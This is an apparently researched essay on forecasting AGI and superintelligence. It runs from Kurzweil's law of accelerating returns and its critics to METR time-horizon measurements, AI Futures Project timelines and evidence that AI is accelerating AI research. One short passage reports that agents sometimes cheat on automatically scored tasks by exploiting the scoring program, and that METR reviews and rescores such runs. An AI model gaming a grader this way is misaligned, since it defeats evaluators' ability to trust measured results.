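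### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology as a whole improves exponentially, even though each individual technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as engineers exhaust its possibilities. By then, another technology has begun its own S-curve. Kurzweil counted five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

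Ray Kurzweil's main evidence was the speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Because the doubling time was shrinking, he called the growth "double exponential".

Kurzweil applied the same idea to technology in general and claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At that rate, he wrote, a century of progress at the 2001 pace would take 25 years. This is correct if progress runs at twice the 2001 pace for the whole first decade, four times for the second and eight times for the last five years (20 + 40 + 40 = 100). If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is about 67 years of progress. A more serious problem is that "a year of progress" has no unit, so nobody can check that the pace doubled. Kurzweil's dates depend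 instead on the price and speed of computers, which can be measured.

Kurzweil gave a simple model of why computing accelerates. Let *V* be the computing power a dollar buys, *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* the amount people spend on computing. He assumed that

*V* is proportional to *W*, and d*W*/d*t* is proportional to *N* × *V*.

Better knowledge gives better computers, and better computers produce knowledge faster. If *N* is constant, both grow exponentially at a fixed rate. If *N* grows exponentially, the growth rate rises exponentially too, and the result is double exponential. (The last formula in his derivation has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, apparently through a slip in the algebra, but the equations do lead to the result he wanted.)

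All the extra acceleration in this model comes from *N*. People must keep spending exponentially more on computing, or the double exponential becomes an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil treated their willingness to keep increasing this spending as part of the trend.

### How he reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil fitted this formula to the twentieth-century data, where *Y* is the year:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((*Y* − 1900)/100) − 11).

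On this curve, the doubling time is about fourteen months in 2000, eleven in 2023 and eight in 2045. Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing capacity as 10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection, or 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Under the formula, $1,000 buys that capacity in late 2023.

He stressed that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its design, with blood-cell-sized robots scanning it from inside by 2030. His date for human-level AI, 2029, therefore allows a few years to develop the software after the hardware becomes cheap, but the curve does not determine how many years that will take. The critical essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do".

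The date of 2045 comes from a further calculation in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second and the world would spend about $10^12 a year on computing. That is 10^9 times as much money, so it would buy 10^35 calculations per second. The book estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, which gives 10^26 for ten billion brains. One year's new computers would therefore have a billion times the computing power of all human brains, and Kurzweil considered this a large enough change to call the Singularity. The formula from 2001 reaches 10^26 per $1,000 only in late 2048, about four years later than the book's projection.

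Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on how much computing power he decided would count as a Singularity. He acknowledged that growth stays finite and that the curve has no mathematical break. Although *Reinventing humanity* describes exponential growth as turning explosive "beyond the knee of the curve", an exponential curve has no knee, and the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes.

Kurzweil has kept both dates, 2029 and 2045. In an interview about his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he told Science Friday that AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a human in conversation, by 2029 and probably sooner, and he stood by 2045. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports that the book gives the same two dates, and quotes him telling The Guardian that people will expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a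 billionfold for the same year. If both figures measure the same thing, the smaller gain should come about seven years earlier on his 2001 curve, but both are given for 2045.

### Checking the curve against a graphics card

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card released in January 2025 at $999, allows a direct check of the figure for 2023. The result depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Low precision is the fairer test because Kurzweil's projections from 2000 onwards count the simple calculations of a neural network, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. The table uses Nvidia's published peak speeds.

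| Precision | Operations per second | When Kurzweil's formula reaches this speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | late 2015 | about 9 years |
| 4-bit | 9.0 × 10^14 | late 2019 | about 5 years |
| 4-bit, skipping some zeros | 1.8 × 10^15 | mid-2020 | about 4½ years |

In the most favourable row, the card reaches an eleventh of the 2 × 10^16 calculations per second that Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy around 2023. At 32 bits, it reaches less than a three-hundredth. Two adjustments to this comparison roughly cancel out. Kurzweil used constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2001 was worth about $1,800 in 2025, so his budget would buy more computing power. But Nvidia counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, where he would probably count one calculation, which would halve the card's figure.

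A five-year delay after a quarter of a century is fairly good for a hardware forecast. However, the delay grows if prices improve more slowly than the formula requires, and the required rate keeps rising. Kurzweil was also too early about supercomputers. He cited a projection that IBM's Blue Gene would reach 10^15 calculations per second by 2005, but BlueGene/L had reached less than a third of that speed by November of that year.

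Kurzweil's forecasts of how people would use the hardware were less reliable. He predicted that by 2009 computers would disappear from view and that glasses and contact lenses would project displays onto the retina. He did better with language, writing in 2001 that computers would learn to read documents by themselves in the second decade of the century and could then read all the world's literature. Language models, which were built without brain scans, came close to this by 2020.

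### Selected points and flattening curves

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen data points that fitted the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding points only makes the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier really thought that some calculator from 1901 offered more for its price than a computer from 2001. That comparison shows that the growth is real, but it does not establish the shape of the curve, which matters more for predicting a date forty years away.

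In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, argued that natural growth follows S-curves, which look like exponentials in their early part. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 99% of its original rate, and a forecaster would hardly notice the difference from an exponential. Yet it would reach the ceiling in fewer than seven more doublings.

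Kurzweil accepted that each individual technology levels off, but argued that a successor had always taken over. He also considered the objection that growth must stop when resources run out, as it does when rabbits fill a new habitat. He thought technology had far more room to grow because each stage provides better tools for the next, and he did not expect computing to approach the physical limits of matter and energy this century.

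That leaves the pattern of new computing technologies successfully replacing old ones four times, and the expectation that this will continue. The pattern is evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the next technology will be ready on time, and a series of S-curves can flatten if each new technology adds less than the last.

Modis also disputed the claim about technology in general, for which Kurzweil had used milestones that Modis had compiled. In a 2021 article, Modis wrote that the exponential trend implied about five new milestones comparable to the transistor or nuclear energy in the previous twenty years, and that he saw none. Someone else might count gene editing or deep learning, so the curve depends on who selects the milestones.

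### Does understanding get harder?

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves objected in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that faster hardware doesn't produce the necessary software. They thought human-level AI would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind, and that this doesn't improve exponentially. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to get further. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

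Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that Paul Allen and Mark Greaves had exaggerated the complexity of the brain's design. The human genome contains that design, and he estimated that it compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. The brain itself is far more intricate than its design because it repeats the same patterns many times and then learns. The estimate puts an upper limit on how long a description of a newborn's brain needs to be, but a short description can still be very hard to find or understand.

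The later success of large neural networks weakened the objection, because their developers needed much less neuroscience than Allen and Greaves considered essential. But the complexity brake could also apply to AI research itself. In Kurzweil's model, a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. If discoveries instead become harder to make, so that with constant spending knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its square root, then knowledge increases with the square of time, which is much slower than exponential growth.

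Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that if AI automates AI research, the feedback from this additional research effort could overcome diminishing returns. This argument repeats Good's fourth step and depends on measurements of AI research that neither Good nor Kurzweil had.

### McDermott's charges and Goertzel's answer

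The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised Kurzweil's book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and Goertzel replied there in 2007 with *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*. According to Proulx's (2007) summary, Goertzel discussed three of McDermott's objections: Kurzweil gives no proof that a Singularity is coming, scanning a brain would not let people understand intelligence, and machines cannot improve themselves without limit.

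Goertzel defended a weaker claim than Kurzweil's. He considered the Singularity a serious hypothesis and thought people then alive might live to see AGI. Because long-term predictions about AGI are difficult, he recommended scenario analysis, in which experts from several fields work out a range of specific futures. His own scenarios included steady incremental progress and dead ends as well as several kinds of Singularity. Goertzel's position concedes McDermott's point about proof but does not require proof, since a possibility can deserve attention before anyone can prove it.

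He also proposed a route to AGI that did not require brain scans, in which AI systems could control characters in virtual worlds and learn language from the people they met there. For example, a population of talking parrots in Second Life, an online world popular at the time, would learn from thousands of human users. He thought this approach could succeed before anyone emulated a whole brain. If so, McDermott's criticism about brain scans would apply to Kurzweil's preferred method but not to AGI in general.

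Goertzel wanted Kurzweil's predicted dates to come with confidence intervals, meaning ranges likely to contain the true date, because people tend to be overconfident. He found Kurzweil too sure of himself and contrasted him with Vinge, who emphasised how unknowable the future is.

Kurzweil wrote that even large errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity would shift his dates by only a few years. Carlsmith's mechanistic estimates run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. By a rough calculation using Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 would buy the lowest figure in 2013 and the highest in late 2025. The ten-thousandfold uncertainty therefore shifts the date by less than thirteen years. This supports his claim, but only because the formula assumes that growth is very fast and that its rate is known. A range of arrival dates would also have to include the time needed to develop the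 software, for which Kurzweil had no comparable curve.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus looked in economic statistics for signs that rapid improvement in computing could make the whole economy grow ever faster. The answer depends on how easily people can replace other things with information and computation. If the price of computing halves and people buy more than twice as much of it, computing takes up a growing share of spending, and its fast progress increasingly drives overall growth. If they buy less than twice as much, its share shrinks, and slower industries hold back overall growth however good computers become.

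Nordhaus therefore checked, among other things, whether information goods were taking a rising share of spending, whether information equipment was becoming a larger part of capital, and whether productivity growth was speeding up. Most of his tests showed no sign of a Singularity. Any trends that were heading toward one were so slow that the economy would take many decades to reach it.

In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, the economist John Quiggin discussed Moore's law and the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. He republished the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) because he thought it already contained the analysis needed for the current debate about AI and economic growth.

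Kurzweil generally responds to such evidence by arguing that exponential growth goes unnoticed until late. Few people paid attention when the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, but everyone noticed when it grew from 20 million to 80 million a decade later. This is a fair warning about small quantities, but it is less convincing against Nordhaus, because computing was no longer a small industry by 2015 and he was measuring whether its share was rising, which can be detected early. His tests are limited more by their use of data from before the recent growth of AI and by their focus on the whole economy, so they could miss an intelligence explosion that began inside a few laboratories.

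### An intelligence explosion without Moore's law

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took Good's passage as the basic argument and removed its dependence on a particular trend. In the version reproduced on the reference page *Intelligence explosion*, Chalmers argues that there will be human-level AI before long, AI smarter than any human soon after, and vastly superhuman AI soon after that. Every premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing prevents it. Chalmers was deliberately vague about time, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

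Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon took a similar approach in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They argued that several different routes lead to human-level AI, and that such an AI would have advantages no brain has. They wrote that they did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that hardware determines progress in software, or that technological trends are exponential rather than S-shaped, so Modis could be right about every curve without refuting them. Bostrom had already described two of the AI's advantages, speed and easy copying. Muehlhauser and Salamon added that its owners could edit its code directly, and that it could use all these advantages to improve itself.

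The weaker assumptions make the forecast much less precise. Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed only a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. They discussed factors that might speed up progress, such as better algorithms and strong economic incentives, and obstacles that might slow it down, such as the end of Moore's law or a collapse of society. Another obstacle was "disinclination", meaning that people might decide not to build such machines, or actively prevent others from doing so. Chalmers thought this was the most likely obstacle.

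## Extrapolating the trends of the 2020s

In the 2020s, forecasters went back to extending particular curves, which Muehlhauser and Salamon had avoided, but by then they could measure what AI systems do as well as how fast computers run. The best-known version of the argument needs no estimate of the brain's speed. It has three premises:

1. The length of task that AI systems can complete will keep doubling at its recent rate.
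2. Systems that can complete tasks of a certain length will be able to take over AI research.
3. Automated AI research will lead to superintelligence soon afterwards.

Researchers have measured the length of tasks that AI models can complete, using models going back to 2019. They have much less evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research, and most of it comes from inside AI companies.

### Growth in computing power, money and algorithms

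AI systems improve partly because developers train them with more computation and use it more efficiently. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper on how AI might develop beyond human level, divide this growth into three factors. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold per year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold per year over the last decade. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together these give

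1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. This is close to the 10.7-fold growth that Crox measured when he checked Cotra's model.

Ten more years at this rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For every AI system that runs today, developers could then run more copies than there are people on Earth. Even if investment stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work would fall by at least a factor of four each year. Work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

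These totals depend heavily on the yearly rates. Genewein and colleagues cite newer estimates that put algorithmic progress at about sixfold per year. Using sixfold instead of threefold would double the yearly growth factor and make the ten-year total about a thousand times larger. HeadTopics' *ジェネワイン氏が警鐘* reports a lower estimate from Genewein, which allows for practical limits on building infrastructure and still gives over a thousand times as many AI agents by 2030 and over a billion times as many within ten years.

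Running more copies of today's AI systems would not necessarily make them more capable. Exponential growth in compute would produce only steady progress if capability follows the law that Vinge half-jokingly proposed for software, but exponential progress if capability rises in proportion to compute. Genewein and colleagues consider both possible, along with anything in between, so forecasters have to measure capability directly.

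### Combining many tests into one index

A single test rarely lasts long enough to show a trend. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks (standard tests for AI) often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its statistical model, the expected score of an AI system on a benchmark is

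1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the system's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. Because many systems have taken several of the same benchmarks, the model can put old and new systems on one scale even if they never took the same test.

Raw scores can mislead because, under this formula, each doubling at low scores takes about the same gain in capability. A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore roughly as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow partly because he failed to appreciate this.

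An index of this kind can show whether progress is speeding up, but its points have no meaning outside the scale. Nobody knows how many points a system needs before it can do AI research.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

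METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR estimates the length of some tasks that lack reliable human times. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

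*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of succeeding at every task at its horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

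In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists METR's results for successive models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, reached 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added a result of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

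### Three doubling times and the dates they give

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. In January 2026, after changing its set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, describes growth of about tenfold per year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

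Part of the difference comes from the choice of years, and part from the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions alone added between 1.3 and 1.9 doublings to the gap between the GPT-4 versions and GPT-5, although the models had not changed. METR notes that the new doubling time is within the margin of error of the old one.

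Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and AI research requires systems to complete a month of human work, or 167 hours. The horizon would then have to double log2(167/16), or 3.4, times. To reach a working year of 2,000 hours, it would have to double 7.0 times. The table also gives dates for a horizon at 80% success, starting from three hours, which Todd says models reached in April 2026. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so the same doubling times apply.

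| Target | Doublings needed | Date at 89 days per doubling | Date at 4 months | Date at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 3.4 | January 2027 | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| Working year, 50% success | 7.0 | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Working month, 80% success | 5.8 | September 2027 | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| Working year, 80% success | 9.4 | July 2028 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

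At 50% success, the choice of doubling time moves the date by 14 months for tasks that take a working month and by 29 months for tasks that take a working year. For working-year tasks, the slowest rate at 80% success gives a date almost four years later than the fastest rate at 50%.

AI would probably need to succeed more than half the time to do research. If a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours, the type of curve METR uses implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes. That figure depends on the curve's shape far from most of the data. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

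The starting point is uncertain too. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few left to test its upper limit. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. It is therefore much easier for AI to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

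This makes the recent speed-up harder to dismiss. On Lee's figures, models crossed most of the easy stretch in the period from GPT-4 to o1, when their time horizon doubled about every six months. It then rose from 40 minutes to twelve hours in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months, on tasks whose difficulty did increase with length. Even if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was only five hours, the doubling time after o1 was under five months. Todd adds that in early 2025 forecasters could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, and that it did. A doubling time of about four months therefore fits the period since 2024 better than one of seven months. The 89-day estimate depends more heavily on the uncertain values for the longest horizons.

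None of this shows that growth will stay exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which eventually rises faster than an exponential. METR did not try fitting an S-curve because it had seen no slowing. But S-curves look exponential at first, so Modis's objection to Kurzweil applies here too.

### What length of task is long enough?

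The table is based on the assumption that AI can take over research once it can do tasks that take a person a month or a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, has tried to replace this assumption with a model. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and becomes far better than people at every kind of mental work within about a year of automating coding.

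The group's model first predicts the arrival of an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute such an AI would need. Lifland and colleagues describe two large weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and forecasters disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as compute increases.

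The second disagreement matters a lot over many doublings. For example, if the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. All later doublings together would take less than another 20 months, so the horizon would become infinite 40 months after the start. An infinite horizon makes sense if it means that a system can continue any task for as long as a person could, but the prediction depends heavily on a small assumption about the curve.

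In August 2026, the group added a measure of how much AI speeds up software engineers, which it calls coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1, and an increase from 1.5 to 2 counts as a doubling. This measure is closer to actual work, but the forecasters still have to guess how much uplift amounts to an Automated Coder. The new methods made the group's forecasts only slightly earlier.

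Todd reports the group's estimate that events up to that point had moved 70–90% as quickly as in *AI 2027*. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year by then.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI speeds up its own development, extending past trends will give dates that are too late. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October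 2025, though it thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to 凤凰网, other ways of estimating the test questions' difficulty gave ratios from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

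The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when one includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it added newer, unreleased models. Outside researchers cannot test those models, so they cannot check the strongest part of the evidence.

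METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying that it could help competitors. METR acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. It also warned that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

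Anthropic's employees gave a much larger figure in informal polls, where users of its most capable internal model said that on average it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's productivity is different from a company's rate of progress. For example, if 55% of a project is waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other 45% twelve times as fast, the project takes 59% as long as before, an overall speed-up of only 1.7 times. These numbers are invented, but they show how a huge gain in individual productivity can coexist with a much smaller gain in overall progress.

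Most of the gain so far has come from AI that assists human researchers. The Indian Express quotes METR as saying that "there are some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". The evidence therefore suggests that AI is helping somewhat to advance AI research, but does not show that this process could continue without people.

### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

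*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's report to revise its forecasts five days after the report came out. It calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. This agrees with attributing to AI 80% of the 0.9 increase on Anthropic's index, or about 0.7. If the overall speed-up is only 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same 80% share gives a speed-up from AI of 1.24.

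A speed-up of 1.7 put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Lifland and colleagues had not expected so large a speed-up. Three months earlier, the chance of one by November 2026 was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

They now focused on a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them thought that this would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. They obtained the following dates from different methods:

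| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift in software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

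These forecasts are less independent than they seem, because most of them use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic, and an error in either would affect several rows at once. The date of February 2027 deserves particular caution. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the runs of their model that produced a speed-up as large as METR's estimate. This is a sound way to learn from new evidence if the model is right, but such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance under the model, so the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast became later, because the speed-up was then growing more slowly than in most of the runs.

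In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that small differences in how quickly growth accelerates can change the date dramatically.

### Tidy tasks and real work

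METR's horizon tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls many of them extremely unrealistic and cites METR's own list of differences from real work. The agents do not have to cooperate or compete with others, they seldom have to economise on a scarce resource, and few tasks penalise mistakes. Witkin also argues that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample.

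Agents can also sometimes cheat on automatically scored tasks by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR uses software and human reviewers to find such runs and decide whether to rescore them. The set contains few tasks that the best models still fail, so a handful of these decisions could change those models' horizons considerably.

The human times also come from people new to the project, whom METR compares to new employees or freelancers. They would need longer than someone who already knows the code, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of an experienced employee's work. In other research, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole than when a program scores it.

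How much these problems affect the date depends on whether the gap between tests and real work stays constant. If the horizon on real work is always a tenth of the horizon on METR's tasks, it grows at the same rate but reaches any given length 3.3 doublings later, a delay of 10 to 23 months at the rates above. METR found that horizons in several other fields differ in length but follow similar exponential trends, which supports the possibility of a constant gap.

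If the real-work horizon grows more slowly, the gap keeps widening and the dates in the table could be wrong by many years. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is happening. He uses OpenAI's data on the length of internal research tasks that its models complete with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

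Naam's data come from the kind of work the argument is about, which makes them more relevant than a benchmark. But they cover only four months, about one doubling at the middle rate, and they describe work that employees chose to give to AI. If employees hand over harder tasks as the models improve, the measured success rate rises more slowly than the models' ability. More months of data would help separate a slow trend from a temporary one.

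METR addressed the limits of its old tasks in an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

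Developers have made much of their progress in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward for success. This works best when a program can check the answer immediately. A researcher who chooses a new direction may not know for months whether the choice was good, and people may disagree even then. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate skill at this kind of choice in the first row of their table. The poor results on designing evaluations are therefore direct evidence against their earliest dates, though those results come from only a few kinds of task.

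### From automated research to superintelligence

A Superhuman AI Researcher would be better than people at AI research, but a superintelligence has to excel in practically every field. Lifland and colleagues use the term Top-Expert-Dominating AI for systems better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and give such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. One of their methods, a simple model by Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating.

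Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar. They require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. A system could surpass the best individual minds, as Bostrom's definition requires, and still fall far short of this.

Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which could operate together. Developers could build larger versions of existing kinds of systems, or discover a different kind. Large groups of AI systems could achieve together what one system cannot. AI could also improve AI, as in Good's intelligence explosion. They do not estimate how long any route would take.

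The speed of the last route depends on whether AI's growing research output outpaces the growing difficulty of further improvements. In a simple model, let *A* be AI capability and suppose that

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1 + *c*).

If *c* is zero, the two effects balance and capability grows exponentially. If *c* is negative, growth is slower than exponential. If *c* is positive, growth is hyperbolic and capability becomes infinite after 1/(*c* × *k*) years, starting from *A* = 1. With *k* equal to 1 per year, this takes two years when *c* is 0.5 and ten years when *c* is 0.1, but capability never becomes infinite when *c* is −0.1. Real systems reach limits long before that point, so the formula can describe only the early part of the process.

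Genewein and colleagues warn that the difference between the accelerating and slowing effects is hard to measure early in the process and may change later. One year of faster progress at Anthropic is not enough to determine the sign of *c*, especially if some of the acceleration had other causes. Automated research might also improve fastest at tasks that computers can check, leaving gaps in the broad ability that superintelligence requires.

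### What could slow the growth

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* argues that developers can probably keep scaling up AI until 2030. On current trends, the largest models would by then require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and gigawatts of electrical power. Epoch AI thinks these requirements can be met, and expects investors to pay if AI companies' revenues keep growing at their current rate. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would become major bottlenecks at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this conclusion.

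*METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power used for reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds only 9% to total training compute when it starts at 1% of the total, but makes the total five and a half times as large when it starts at half. Time horizons that grew quickly because of the early increases would then return to a slower rate of growth. The post still said the current rate suggested AGI in about three years.

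The dates would also change if people stopped increasing their investment. The yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues calculate would fall from 11.25-fold to 4.5-fold. If horizons keep pace with effective compute, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to about six and a half months. Counting from March 2026, the horizon at 50% success would then reach a working year around the end of 2029 instead of July 2028.

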